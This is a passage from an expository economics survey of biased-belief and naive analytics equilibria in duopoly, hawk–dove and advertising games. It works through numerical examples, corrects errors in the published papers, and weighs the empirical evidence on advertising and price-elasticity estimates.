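with the subscripts exchanged for firm 2's output. The firm with the larger error produces more, and since both sell at the same price it also earns more. With errors of 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the firms earn 0.101 and 0.078. If both reduced their errors by 0.1, they would earn 0.120 and 0.090.

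Suppose firms can differ only in the size of a constant error, x1 for firm 1 and x2 for firm 2. Firm 1's profit is greatest when x1 = (1 − x2)/4, so a firm facing an accurate rival does best with an error of 1/4, which makes it the Stackelberg leader. If both firms adopt their best error, each has an error of 1/5 and earns 0.08, compared with 0.111 if both had accurate beliefs. Neither has a reason to correct its error alone, so the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which the firms choose errors instead of actions.

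Schroeder, Tremblay and Tremblay (2022), in *CEO Bias and Product Substitutability in Oligopoly Games*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Owners first hire chief executives, who then choose quantities. An executive may misjudge how closely the two firms' products compete, and therefore how much the rival's output lowers the firm's price. With linear demand, underestimating this effect leads to the same decisions as seeing only a fraction of the rival's output. Both owners hire executives who underestimate it, so the firms produce more and earn less than they would with unbiased executives. As the products become identical, the equilibrium fraction approaches 2/3. In the running example, each firm would then produce 3/8 and earn about 0.094.

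The constant error leads to an output of 0.4 and the proportional error to 0.375, and both are BBE outcomes. The direction of the prediction is therefore more robust than its size, which depends on the kinds of mistake firms can make. BBE allows all monotone, continuous mistakes, so it predicts a range.

In an online appendix, Heller and Winter consider a player who only sometimes notices that the rival has changed. Collusion and pessimism are still ruled out, whatever the probability of noticing. But the construction that supports the remaining outcomes needs a probability close to 1, because the threat to expand does not deter a firm whose cut goes unnoticed.

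### A contradiction in the published example

A sentence in the original paper contradicts all this. The two numbered findings in the Cournot example are that more wishful thinking by both firms lowers their profits and that the more wishful firm earns more than the other. The conclusion that follows, however, is that wishful thinking is "beneficial to social welfare" but harms the player who has more of it. That conclusion belongs to the paper's pricing example. The same sentence is in Heller and Winter's accepted manuscript of 2019, so the mistake isn't limited to one copy.

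The difference between the two firms' profits settles the matter:

π1 − π2 = (q1 − q2)(1 − q1 − q2).

The second bracket is the price, which is positive in every BBE, so the more wishful firm, which produces more, also earns more. The paper instead gives the formula from the pricing example. If its symbols stand for unused capacity, that formula happens to have the right sign but gives half the true difference. The introduction also wrongly describes underinvestment under substitutes as investing more than the best reply. The direction is correct in the formal statement and the proof.

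"Social welfare" in these examples means only the firms' joint profit, but buyers gain from overproduction. In the running example, consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay) is Q²/2. It rises from 0.222 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.364 at the highest total output in a BBE, which more than offsets the fall in joint profit from 0.222 to 0.125. Schroeder and colleagues also judge their equilibrium with biased executives better for society than the ordinary Cournot outcome.

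### Hawk–dove

The same pattern appears outside markets, in the hawk–dove game with the payoffs used earlier. Playing dove counts as investing because it helps the rival. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player is a hawk and the other a dove. In the third, each plays dove with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average.

Heller and Winter show in their online appendix that BBE adds only outcomes with more fighting. In every BBE except the two with one hawk and one dove, each player plays dove with probability at most 1/3 and earns at least 1/2, which is what a dove earns against an opponent who always plays hawk. If both play dove with the same probability, that probability lies between about 0.23 and 1/3.

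Suppose each player plays dove with probability 1/4. Against such a rival, dove has an expected payoff of 0.625 and hawk 0.5, so a player with accurate beliefs would always play dove. But each player believes that the rival plays dove a third of the time. The two actions then look equally good, so each player is willing to play hawk three times out of four. They fight in 56% of encounters, instead of 44% at the mixed Nash equilibrium, and each has an expected payoff of 0.53. Neither can escape this outcome by becoming more peaceful, because if one plays dove more than a quarter of the time, the other raises an already optimistic estimate and always plays hawk.

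In a BBE, no player plays dove with a probability strictly between 1/3 and 1. If one did, a rival who sometimes plays dove would gain by always playing hawk, and monotonicity would prevent the player from responding by playing hawk more often. If the rival already always plays hawk, the player would gain by always playing dove. The players also can't both always play dove, for the reason given when BBE was defined.

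### Pricing, where wishful thinking helps both firms

In the pricing game, each firm's best reply to a rival's price p is (p + 1)/2. Heller and Winter cap prices at 3, so no belief justifies a price above 2. The BBE outcomes are the pairs of prices up to 2 in which each firm charges at least its best reply to the other's real price. The minimum-profit condition never binds. In all of these outcomes, both prices are at least 1, the Nash price, and each firm earns at least its Nash profit of 1/2. The limit of 2 comes from the cap rather than the theory, and a higher cap would allow higher prices.

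If each firm overestimates the other's price by x, both charge 1 + x and earn (1 + x)/2. An error of 1 therefore raises their prices from 1 to 2 and doubles their profits. Heller and Winter support this outcome with the belief that a rival charges 2p − 1 when it actually charges p, for p between 1/2 and 2. The best reply to 2p − 1 is p, so a firm with this belief matches its rival's price. If the rival changes its price, both prices move together. At any matched price p below 2, the rival earns p/2, so it wants to charge more.

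In the Cournot game, matching also supports the joint optimum, but only if firms believe that a rival produces less when it actually produces more. Matching under complements does not require such a belief, because a firm already wants to move in the same direction as its rival and only has to exaggerate the change.

The more wishful firm does worse than its rival in the pricing game. The difference in profits is

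π1 − π2 = (p1 − p2)(1 − p1 − p2)/2.

This looks like the Cournot formula, but both prices are at least 1, so the second bracket is negative and the firm with the higher price earns less. Heller and Winter compare wishful thinking here to a public good because both firms benefit from it and the firm that supplies more of it gets the smaller share. Every consumer in this model buys one unit whatever the price, so a common price increase transfers money from consumers to firms.

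Small errors can matter a lot under complements. In one of Heller and Winter's examples, two partners choose how much effort to put into a project, and each one's best reply is 90% of the other's effort. In the only Nash equilibrium, neither makes any effort and both get nothing. But if each overestimates the other's effort by about a ninth, each matches the other's actual effort, and they can sustain an effort of 0.9 and a payoff of 0.36 each.

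### Mixed games and pessimism

Wishful thinking is an equilibrium bias under both substitutes and complements because of how the two players' reactions combine. Schroeder and colleagues split a bias's effect on profit into a direct effect, from the change in the firm's own choice, and an indirect effect, from the rival's reaction. At the Nash equilibrium, the firm's choice is already optimal, so a small change in it affects profit almost entirely through the rival's reaction.

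Suppose player 1 comes to believe that player 2 invests slightly more. Player 1's own investment changes in proportion to the slope of player 1's best reply, and player 2's reaction is proportional to the product of both slopes. That product is positive whether both slopes are positive or both are negative, so in either case the wishful belief leads player 2 to invest more, which benefits player 1.

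If the slopes have opposite signs, the product is negative and pessimism is profitable instead. Heller and Winter give the example of a market for differentiated products in which one firm sets its quantity and the other its price. A quantity-setter that underestimates its rival's price produces less, the price-setter responds by charging more, and the quantity-setter benefits. Similarly, a price-setter that overestimates its rival's output charges less, the quantity-setter responds by producing less, and the price-setter benefits. In any BBE of such a game, neither player thinks wishfully, except possibly one whose strategy is at the end of its range.

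A variant of matching pennies shows that pessimism can help both players. Player 1 wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and player 2 the reverse. Each player who shows heads also gives the other 3. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose heads half the time and earn 1.5 on average. In one BBE, both always choose heads, so player 1 earns 4 and player 2 earns 2. Each believes that the other chooses heads only half the time, so each is indifferent between heads and tails and willing to choose heads. Player 2 would earn 4 by switching to tails if player 1 didn't react, but player 1 notices any move away from heads and switches to tails as well, so player 2 loses 1.

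### Two predictions

Heller and Winter draw two empirical predictions from these results. The first is that players find it harder to sustain payoffs above the Nash equilibrium level under strategic substitutes than under strategic complements. They cite experiments by Potters and Suetens, who found more cooperation under complements. A failure to cooperate under complements wouldn't count against the prediction, because it concerns which outcomes beliefs can sustain, and the Nash outcome is possible in both kinds of game. Stable collusion in a one-shot quantity game would count against it. Output above the Nash level fits BBE but is weak evidence for it, since other mistakes and motives also lead firms to produce more.

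The second prediction is that wishful thinking is more common than pessimism, but that some interactions produce pessimism. It depends on Heller and Winter's judgement that mixed games are rarer than the other two kinds, which they don't support with a count. They point to experiments in which people tend towards wishful thinking, though the tendency varies with the setting and sometimes disappears. A general liking for good news would also produce that tendency. Pessimism in mixed games is the more distinctive part of the prediction, because players who simply enjoyed optimistic beliefs would be optimistic in those games too. However, Heller and Winter cite no experiment that compares beliefs across the three kinds of game.

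## Naive analytics equilibrium: misjudging one's own demand

A firm can know exactly what its rival charges and still set the wrong price because it misjudges its own demand. *Naive analytics* (Berman and Heller, 2025) builds a solution concept on this mistake. The paper first circulated in October 2020 as *Naive analytics equilibrium*, and an April 2021 draft sets out the propositions and examples in detail. In that draft, each firm hires an analyst to estimate how sensitive its demand is. The published version replaces the analyst with an algorithm, but the main results are the same.

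A firm's estimate of how much its sales respond to its price is α times the true value, so an accurate firm has α = 1. If raising the price by 1 reduces sales by 10, a firm with α = 0.6 thinks it reduces them by 6. In a naive analytics equilibrium (NAE), each firm chooses what looks optimal given its estimate, and no firm would earn more real profit with a different α once its rivals had adjusted.

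In a naive analytics equilibrium (NAE), firms misjudge their own demand, not their rival's strategy. NAE still belongs with biased-belief equilibrium (BBE), because firms in both maximise profit given a false belief. In both, the mistake raises a firm's profit only because of how the rival responds.

### How discounts on slow days create the bias

*Naive analytics equilibrium* opens with an example in which two firms with zero costs sell competing products. A firm that charges x while its rival charges y sells an average of 20 − x + 0.8y units a day, with ε more on busy days and ε fewer on slow days. To learn how customers respond to its price, the firm offers a discount on some days and compares sales. Its staff choose slow days for the discounts because they then have time to change the prices.

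Suppose the discount is 5 and ε is 1. The discount adds 5 sales, but the analyst compares slow days at the low price with busy days at the full price and sees a gain of only 3. The estimate is 3/5 of the true effect, so α = 0.6. In general, for a discount of size Δ, α = (Δ − 2ε)/Δ. An analyst who picked the discount days at random, or who adjusted for the weather that made some days slow, would estimate the effect correctly.

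Repeating the test doesn't help if the staff keep choosing the days, because the firm finds the same sensitivity each time and its price still looks optimal. This partly answers a difficulty with BBE, where a firm's own sales records could contradict its belief about its rival. Here the firm draws the wrong conclusion from accurate records.

### Acting on the estimate

A firm's profit π depends on its choice x directly and through its demand q. At the best choice,

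∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂q)(∂q/∂x) = 0.

Berman and Heller assume that the firm knows the first two derivatives: how its choice affects profit at a given level of demand, and what an extra sale is worth. It misjudges only the last one, so it solves

∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂q) · α(∂q/∂x) = 0.

In the example, this becomes q − αx = 0, which gives a price of

x = (20 + 0.8y)/(1 + α).

A firm that underestimates its customers' sensitivity therefore charges more at any given rival price. The next table shows what happens when each firm is either accurate or naive, with α = 0.6. It reproduces the draft's results to one more decimal place. Firm 1 comes first in each pair.

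| | Firm 2 accurate | Firm 2 naive |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 accurate | prices 16.7, 16.7; profits 277.8, 277.8 | prices 18.8, 21.9; profits 351.6, 287.1 |
| Firm 1 naive | prices 21.9, 18.8; profits 287.1, 351.6 | prices 25, 25; profits 375, 375 |

Each firm earns more by being naive, whatever its rival does. If both are naive, prices rise by half and profits by about a third. As in the pricing game with biased beliefs, the rival of a single naive firm gains even more than the naive firm does.

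### Both firms act as leaders

A fully informed firm that could commit to a price against a naive rival would choose 25. The rival responds to a price of x with (20 + 0.8x)/1.6, or 12.5 + 0.5x. Foreseeing this, the informed firm would earn x(30 − 0.6x), which is greatest at x = 25. The naive firm chooses the same price without foreseeing the rival's response.

*Naive analytics equilibrium* proves that every firm in an NAE acts as a Stackelberg leader with biased followers. A set of biases and choices is an NAE exactly when each firm's choice looks optimal given its estimate and is also its Stackelberg-leader strategy against the others' biases.

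When both firms charge 25, each firm's best reply is really 20. A firm that discovered this and cut its price to 20 would raise its profit from 375 to 400 as long as its rival stayed at 25. Once the rival responded by cutting to 22.5, the firm's profit would fall to 360. Even a perfectly designed price experiment would therefore make a money-losing cut look profitable if it ended before the rival responded. The theory depends on rivals reacting and on firms judging their analysts by profits after the reaction. When rivals are slow to change their prices, the accurate analyst looks better.

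The number 0.6 comes from the rival's reaction. When a firm raises its price by 1, its naive rival raises its own by 0.5, which restores 0.4 of the one sale the firm would otherwise have lost, so the firm loses only 0.6. The analyst's estimate is correct for the effect of a price increase after the rival reacts, but not for the effect with the rival's price held fixed.

For two firms with demand a − bx + cy, the same reasoning gives

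(1 − α1)(1 + α2) = c²/b²,

and the condition for firm 2 is the same with the subscripts exchanged. Both can hold only if the firms have equal biases, so

α = √(1 − c²/b²).

With b = 1 and c = 0.8, this is 0.6. If neither firm's price affects the other's sales, c is zero and accurate estimates are best. The bias grows as the link between the products gets stronger. Two firms with different demand functions still have the same α, which depends on c1c2/(b1b2).

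NAE makes a much sharper prediction than BBE. BBE allows every Nash outcome, as well as outcomes in which a stubborn firm leads an accurate one. The pricing duopoly has only one NAE, and it is neither kind of outcome. Unlike a stubborn firm, a naive firm always responds to its rival's price, so the rival can always gain by influencing it. Data that fit Nash equilibrium would therefore count against NAE in any duopoly where each firm's price affects the other's demand.

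### Complementary goods, where naivety hurts both

The terms are confusing because competing goods are substitutes for the buyer, while their prices are strategic complements. The prices of complementary goods, such as kitchen appliances and cooking ingredients, are strategic substitutes. When one seller raises its price, the other sells less and so wants to charge less.

Let demand be 20 − x − 0.8y. The equilibrium bias is again 0.6 because α depends on c². The draft has no numerical example for this case, but the following results come from its formulas.

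| | Firm 2 accurate | Firm 2 naive |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 accurate | prices 7.1, 7.1; profits 51.0, 51.0 | prices 6.3, 9.4; profits 39.1, 52.7 |
| Firm 1 naive | prices 9.4, 6.3; profits 52.7, 39.1 | prices 8.3, 8.3; profits 41.7, 41.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If only one firm is naive, it raises its price, its partner responds by charging less, and the naive firm gains at the partner's expense. But the partner also earns more by being naive, and when both are naive each earns 18% less than if both were accurate. A single owner of both products would charge 5.6 for each, so the firms already charge too much for their joint good at the Nash equilibrium, and naivety moves their prices further from 5.6. For competing goods, a single owner would charge 50, and naivety moves prices toward that level.

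The general result has the same pattern. *Naive analytics equilibrium* shows that under strategic complements, every firm earns more in an NAE than in some Nash equilibrium of the game without biases. Under strategic substitutes, every firm earns less in an NAE than in a Nash equilibrium if both equilibria are symmetric. In the linear pricing model with complementary goods, every firm earns less in the NAE even if the firms differ.

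The firms' prices can also be read as wishful thinking about the rival, because each naive seller acts as if the rival's price were more favorable than it really is. A naive seller of a competing good who charges 25 when the rival also charges 25 acts like an accurate seller who believes the rival charges 37.5. A naive seller of a complementary good who charges 8.3 when the partner also charges 8.3 acts like an accurate seller who believes the partner charges 4.2.

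If the goods are complementary, discounts on slow days would still lead a careless analyst to underestimate price sensitivity, which is the bias that survives in the theory. Another source of error in the draft, simultaneous discounts, would have the opposite effect. Competing shops often discount at the same time, for example before holidays. Each shop's discount then seems less effective than it is because its rival is also cutting prices, so the analyst underestimates sensitivity. With complementary goods, the partner's discount brings in extra customers, so the shop's own discount seems more effective than it is and the analyst overestimates sensitivity.

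### Which way the estimate errs

Whether firms overestimate or underestimate depends on three signs:

| Choice | Effect of own higher choice on profit at fixed demand | Effect of rival's higher choice on profit | Strategic relation | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, competing goods | + | + | complements (+) | too low |
| Price, complementary goods | + | − | substitutes (−) | too low |
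| Advertising that helps the rival | − | + | complements (+) | too high |
| Advertising that hurts the rival | − | − | substitutes (−) | too high |

Firms overestimate sensitivity if the number of plus signs is even and underestimate it if the number is odd. The 2021 draft states this correctly in words and in its summary table, but the inequalities in the formal proposition are reversed. A remark that naive firms "overestimate elasticity" in price competition is also a mistake.

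In all four cases, a firm gains by choosing above its true best reply, because the rival's reaction then helps it. The firm will set a price that high only if it underestimates how much customers care about price, and will spend that much on advertising only if it overestimates how strongly they respond to it.

*Naive analytics equilibrium* also applies the rule to teams whose members' efforts reinforce each other. Effort is costly and benefits the others, as with advertising that helps a rival, so members overestimate what their own work contributes. They work harder and are all better off than in the least productive Nash equilibrium. Berman and Heller offer this as an explanation for overconfidence among entrepreneurs and salespeople.

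### Advertising against a rival

In the advertising model, a firm with budget x facing a rival with budget y sells

a + b√x + c√(xy)

and earns a fixed margin p on each sale. Extra spending has diminishing returns. If c is positive, one firm's advertising makes the other's more effective, as may happen when the product is new and any advertisement draws attention to it. If c is negative, the firms are mainly trying to win the same customers, and each firm's advertising weakens the other's. Budgets are then strategic substitutes.

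Both firms overestimate the effect of their advertising by the same factor,

α = 2/(1 + √(1 − c1c2p1p2)),

which always lies between 1 and 2. Take p = 1, b = 20 and c = −0.8 for both firms. Then α is 1.25, and each firm spends 69.4 instead of the 51.0 it would spend at Nash. The profit from advertising falls from 51.0 to 41.7. These are the same profits as for complementary goods, because the two games are identical if the square root of the budget takes the place of the price. A firm that alone overestimates its advertising therefore earns 52.7 and leaves its accurate rival with 39.1.

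The draft describes several ways such an overestimate can arise. A platform that aims to maximise sales shows advertisements to people already likely to buy, so those who see an advertisement buy more than those who don't, even if it has no effect. Some firms increase advertising after an unusually bad month and credit it for a recovery that would usually have happened anyway. When rivals advertise at the same time, each firm may mistake the other's contribution for its own, but this produces an overestimate only if a firm's advertising also helps its rival.

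### Cournot competition and identical goods

The draft mentions that Cournot competition satisfies the assumptions of the general theory but doesn't work it out. In a quantity game, the market price takes the place of demand. The sign rule implies that a naive firm underestimates how much its own output lowers the price, so it produces too much.

Suppose the products differ, so that firm 1's price is 1 − q1 − cq2 and firm 2's is 1 − q2 − cq1. When c = 1, the goods are identical, as in the running Cournot example. A firm with bias α produces (1 − cqj)/(1 + α), where qj is the rival's output. This output has the same form as the price of a complementary good, so the equilibrium bias is √(1 − c²).

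| c | α | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Nash profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.423 | 0.366 | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.104 | 0.128 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.442 | 0.138 | 0.061 | 0.115 |
| 1 (limit) | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |

As the goods become identical, α falls towards 0 and the price falls towards cost. A firm with α close to 0 thinks that its output has almost no effect on the price. The two large firms here come to believe what economists usually assume small firms in a competitive market believe.

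With identical goods, each firm wants to be a little more naive than its rival. A firm's best α against an accurate rival is 1/2, which makes it the Stackelberg leader. The best response to 1/2 is 1/3, the best response to 1/3 is 1/4, and so on. Berman and Heller require α to be positive, so the firms approach the zero-profit outcome but never reach it.

This outcome lies outside the range of BBE, in which each Cournot firm earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625. A firm that misjudges only its rival's output never produces more than 1/2, but one that misjudges its own effect on the price can expand much further when its rival cuts back. If its α is 0.1, it produces 0.833, while an accurate rival produces 0.083 and earns only 0.007. Misjudging one's own demand can therefore look like wishful thinking at a given pair of quantities, yet lead to a much harsher response to a change in the rival's output.

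By contrast, firms in Schroeder and colleagues' model, whose executives misjudge the rival's effect on the price, still earn about 0.094 each when the goods are identical. Mistaken firms in a quantity game can therefore earn slightly less than Nash profits or almost nothing, depending on which effect on the price they misjudge.

### More firms and mergers

A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it does best with accurate estimates. In the draft's model of symmetric firms selling competing goods, the bias is greatest with two firms and shrinks as more enter. If each firm's demand is 20 minus its own price plus 0.9 times the average market price, α is 0.57 with two firms, 0.71 with three and 0.92 with ten. Prices exceed their Nash level by 56%, 33% and 8%, respectively.

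The bias fades as the number of firms grows because each firm has less influence on the others. This is an assumption of the model, in which each rival's price affects a firm's demand less when there are more rivals. For complementary goods, the draft's explicit formula has a sign error when there are three or more firms, but α still approaches 1 in the corrected formula.

These biases would mislead a regulator who assumed that firms measure demand correctly. With three firms in the same market and zero costs, each charges 33.3. The regulator, who can't see costs, would attribute such high prices to a cost of about 9.5 per unit. If two of the firms merged, the regulator would predict a price of 44 for their products. The merged firm would actually charge 46.7 if all firms kept their old biases, and 53.1 once the biases had adjusted to a market with two firms. *Naive analytics equilibrium*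 proves that the regulator's prediction is too low whenever two of three symmetric firms selling competing goods merge.

### Evidence on advertising

Berman and Heller cite field studies in which ordinary analysis overstates the effect of advertising and firms spend as if they believed the inflated estimates. Later large-scale measurements also point to overstatement. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) use 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, each with a randomly chosen control group that saw no advertisements from the campaign. They then set the control group aside and try to recover the effect by comparing users who saw the advertisements with users who could have seen them but didn't. They use two statistical methods to adjust for differences between these users, drawing on more than 5,000 pieces of information about them.

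| Outcome | Median increase in the experiments | Estimate, double machine learning | Estimate, matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook uses auctions to choose who sees an ad, and platforms don't usually keep the details an analyst would need to correct for this. Most advertisers have even less information, so an advertiser who compares people who saw the ad with people who didn't will probably overestimate its effect.

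The size of the errors fits the theory less well. The typical estimate for purchases is about five times the true effect with one method and thirteen times with the other, while the advertising model never supports an α above 2. A firm that overestimated the effect fivefold would profit from measuring better. The comparison is rough, because the experiments measure the effect of a whole campaign, while α concerns the effect of a little more spending. Managers may also discount their analysts' figures. But the flaw in the data would mislead a monopolist just as much as a firm with one close rival, so its existence is not evidence that competition sustains it. A better test would be whether the bias is largest in duopolies and disappears in monopolies and in markets with many small firms, as the draft predicts.

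Running experiments doesn't remove every error either. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a study of the tools that platforms offer for comparing two advertisements. The platform's algorithm shows each advertisement to a different mix of people, so one may win only because its audience was more receptive. Errors could therefore plausibly persist among firms that try to avoid them, but this doesn't indicate whether firms overestimate advertising as a whole.

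Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*, report that advertisers that collect data in more sophisticated ways have the highest returns and are more likely to continue advertising. This seems to contradict the theory, but a firm with lower returns on advertising can still earn higher profits. In the numerical example with negative spillovers, when only one firm overestimates the effect of its advertising, it gets back 1.6 for every 1 it spends, while its accurate rival gets 2. The naive firm still earns more in total because it spends more than twice as much. Sophisticated advertisers may also be better run in other ways. The finding makes it harder to believe that naivety is generally profitable, but only a comparison of total profits after rivals have reacted would show whether it is.

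### Evidence on prices

The evidence on prices is weaker, and the best recent experiment points the other way. Berman and Heller cite studies in which demand looks more sensitive to price after correcting for how shops change prices in response to demand. These studies compare two statistical estimates, so they show an underestimate of price sensitivity only if the correction works.

*Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) provides a better benchmark. A grocery chain in the American Midwest set 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 shops over 35 weeks, while 34 other shops set prices as usual. The price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%, averaged −0.34 with random prices but appeared to be −1.97 in the shops with ordinary prices. The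 shops given random prices had averaged −2.05 before the experiment, so the gap isn't due to unusual customers in those shops.

An analyst using ordinary data from this chain would therefore overestimate price sensitivity almost sixfold, whereas NAE predicts an underestimate. Bray and colleagues explain that such an error can arise if managers discount products at times of peak demand, because the analyst then attributes to the discount an increase in sales that would have happened anyway. In the draft's account, managers discount on slow days, which has the opposite effect, so the direction of the error depends on which habit prevails in a shop. Bray and colleagues also tried the usual corrections, including the use of past prices that Villas-Boas and Winer had proposed in one of the studies Berman and Heller cite, but none eliminated the overestimate.

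The chain's prices also look too low for a firm that underestimates price sensitivity. With an elasticity of −0.34, a shop maximizing profit from that product alone would raise its price. But a supermarket may keep some prices low to attract shoppers who buy other things, so low prices alone don't prove that it misjudged demand.

Reviewers of the 2026 version, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, also question the experiment itself. Roemheld objects that the experimental figures imply profit opportunities far larger than the industry's margins. An anonymous reviewer suggests that part of the gap may come from the shape of the demand curve that the economists assumed. Bray and colleagues report that the gap remains when they separate the estimates by price level and by the size of the price change, which partly answers this second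 objection.

The finding comes from one retailer, so it can't show how firms in general misjudge their customers, but it leaves the prediction about prices without secure support. In the earlier abstract of *Naive analytics equilibrium*, firms underestimate price elasticities and overestimate the effectiveness of advertising "as observed empirically", but Berman and Heller's published abstract applies those words only to advertising.

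## Why a false belief might last

An obvious objection to biased-belief equilibrium (BBE) and naive analytics equilibrium (NAE) is that people who see their results should learn from them. The Cournot firm that believes its rival produces nothing expects a price of 1/2 and keeps selling at 1/4. Heller and Winter raise this objection against level-k reasoning, cursed equilibrium and analogy-based expectation equilibrium, whose defenders usually appeal to cognitive limits. To explain why some of these limits persist and others don't, they argue that people tend to correct beliefs that lose them money, but experience can reinforce a false belief that makes them money.

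Firms keep some beliefs that lose them money. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study by Blake and colleagues that estimated eBay's return on advertising at minus 63%. eBay then dropped its brand advertising, but in a follow-up by Rao and Simonov, only 11% of firms changed their spending in response to information that internet marketing was ineffective. Rao and Simonov suggest that managers may have goals of their own, or may not know how best to estimate demand. Neither explanation involves a rival, so the fact that an error lasts isn't evidence that it is profitable.

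A false belief can benefit its holder by influencing a rival only if the holder keeps acting on it, even when another choice would earn more at the time. The rival must also recognise that the holder behaves differently, and adapt. Finally, the belief has to spread when its holders succeed. Heller and Winter suggest that people commit themselves to beliefs by relying on slanted news sources, by following an ideology, or through traits such as narcissism and naivety. Others can often observe these things, so they also act as signals.

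### Why a small error costs so little

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that the argument that competition drives out firms that don't maximise profit fails in almost every game with continuous choices. Economists have often used this argument to defend profit maximisation. As with wishful thinking in BBE, a small bias directly lowers a player's payoff by a negligible amount, but the rival's reaction usually has a larger effect. In the running Cournot example, a firm that produces 0.01 more than the Nash quantity loses 0.0001 directly and gains about 0.0017 because its accurate rival cuts output.

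Heifetz and colleagues consider families of distortions that range from negative to positive, such as from spite to altruism, with zero meaning no distortion. For almost every combination of game and family, some nonzero distortion benefits a player whose rival has none. They then let types with higher real payoffs become more common, and prove that the population doesn't converge to unbiased players. The theorem doesn't identify which bias replaces accuracy, though if a little optimism helps, a little pessimism usually hurts. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), they study which distributions of preferences emerge in the long run, with overconfidence as one application.

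### How a profitable belief spreads

This work belongs to the indirect evolutionary approach, in which selection acts on a trait that guides choices, such as a preference or a belief, instead of on the choices. Heller and Winter's version has two large populations, one for each role in the game, and members of one meet random members of the other. Everyone in a population starts with the same biased-belief function, but occasionally a few mutants with a different function appear. Their opponents recognise them as a separate group and learn how they behave, but don't need to know what they believe. Newcomers to a population copy a mentor's beliefs, and are more likely to choose a successful mentor.

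Heller and Winter illustrate the process with the two partners who each want to supply 90% of the other's effort. Biased partners sustain an effort of 0.9 and earn 0.36 each. A mutant with accurate beliefs cuts effort to 0.81 and at first earns slightly more, 0.3645. The biased partner then cuts to 0.81 as well, which reduces the mutant's payoff to 0.29. Further cuts take both partners' efforts and payoffs towards zero, so newcomers rarely copy the mutant.

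A similar pattern appears in the Cournot outcome where each firm underestimates the other's output by 0.2 and earns 0.08. A firm that corrects its belief cuts its output and earns more until its rival reacts. Once both have adjusted, the accurate firm produces 0.267 to its rival's 0.467 and earns only 0.071. In both examples, accuracy raises a player's payoff at first but lowers it later. The evolutionary argument therefore works only if opponents settle into their new behaviour before anyone decides whom to imitate, which Heller and Winter assume.

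Heller and Winter prove that strong BBE is equivalent to a standard definition of evolutionary stability, adapted from work by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya. The definition requires only that mutants earn no more than the incumbents, so mutants that earn exactly as much can accumulate. This weakens the case for the Nash outcome when that outcome depends on firms that are blind at 1/3. Accurate firms earn just as much as blind ones against blind rivals, so they could become common by chance. A firm in the other population would then gain by producing slightly more than 1/3. Heller and Winter note that if a population state had to resist simultaneous mutations in both populations, it would need to satisfy a stricter concept than strong BBE.

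### Owners who hire biased managers

Delegation offers a different justification. Two owners with accurate beliefs each choose an agent with a particular bias, and the agents then play the game. Heller and Winter show that the weak BBEs are exactly the outcomes of this two-stage game when owners foresee how the agents will play. The result requires that the agents can observe each other's biases.

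Schroeder and colleagues apply the idea to chief executives who misjudge how much their decisions raise profit. Their model in *CEO confidence bias and strategic choice* (2022) predicts that owners hire overconfident executives under both strategic substitutes and strategic complements. If choices are substitutes for one firm and complements for the other, both owners prefer underconfident executives. Wishful thinking and pessimism follow the same pattern in BBE. Tying the executive's pay to profit doesn't remove the bias, because the executive already believes the chosen policy maximises profit.

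Kyle and Wang (1997) had made a similar argument about financial markets in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*. Two informed traders compete much as Cournot firms do. A trader who overestimates the quality of their own information trades more aggressively, so a rational rival trades less, and the overconfident trader can earn more as a result. For some parameter values, two funds face a prisoner's dilemma in which both hire overconfident managers.

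Overconfidence works as a commitment only if it changes behaviour in a way that helps the overconfident player. Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Are Overconfident Players More Likely to Win Tournaments and Contests?*, studies contests in which a player's chance of winning depends on their share of total effective effort. A player who overestimates the effect of their own effort is always less likely to win than an equally able rational rival, because they believe they are already ahead and see less value in trying harder. Both players exert less effort than two rational players would, and the rational player is better off. In some tournaments, slight overconfidence makes a player more likely to win, but strong overconfidence makes them more likely to lose.

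The evidence on executives supports the existence of biases better than the strategic explanation for them. *CEO confidence bias and strategic choice* cites Malmendier and Tate's finding that many large corporations hire overconfident chief executives, but overconfident people may be more likely to seek such jobs or impress a board. The model also assumes that owners learn each candidate's bias before hiring, and that both firms know everything relevant about the game.

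### When rivals can't see the difference

Heller and Winter's online appendix also works out the Cournot game for rivals who notice a deviant only with probability p and otherwise play as usual. For every value of p, there is a strong equilibrium with one stubborn firm (the leader) and one accurate firm. The leader produces 1/(3 − p), and the accurate firm produces (2 − p)/(2(3 − p)).

| Chance of noticing a deviant | Leader's output | Accurate rival's output | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
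|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.25 | 0.364 | 0.318 | 0.116 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| 0.75 | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.123 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

The leader's profit is (2 − p)/(2(3 − p)²), but the appendix leaves out the square. As p falls, the stubborn firm's output moves from the Stackelberg-leader quantity to the Nash quantity, and its belief about its rival becomes correct.

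Heller and Winter also show that two accurate firms can't sustain the Nash outcome for any p above zero. A firm that raises its output by a small h changes its expected profit by

ph/6 − (1 − p/2)h²,

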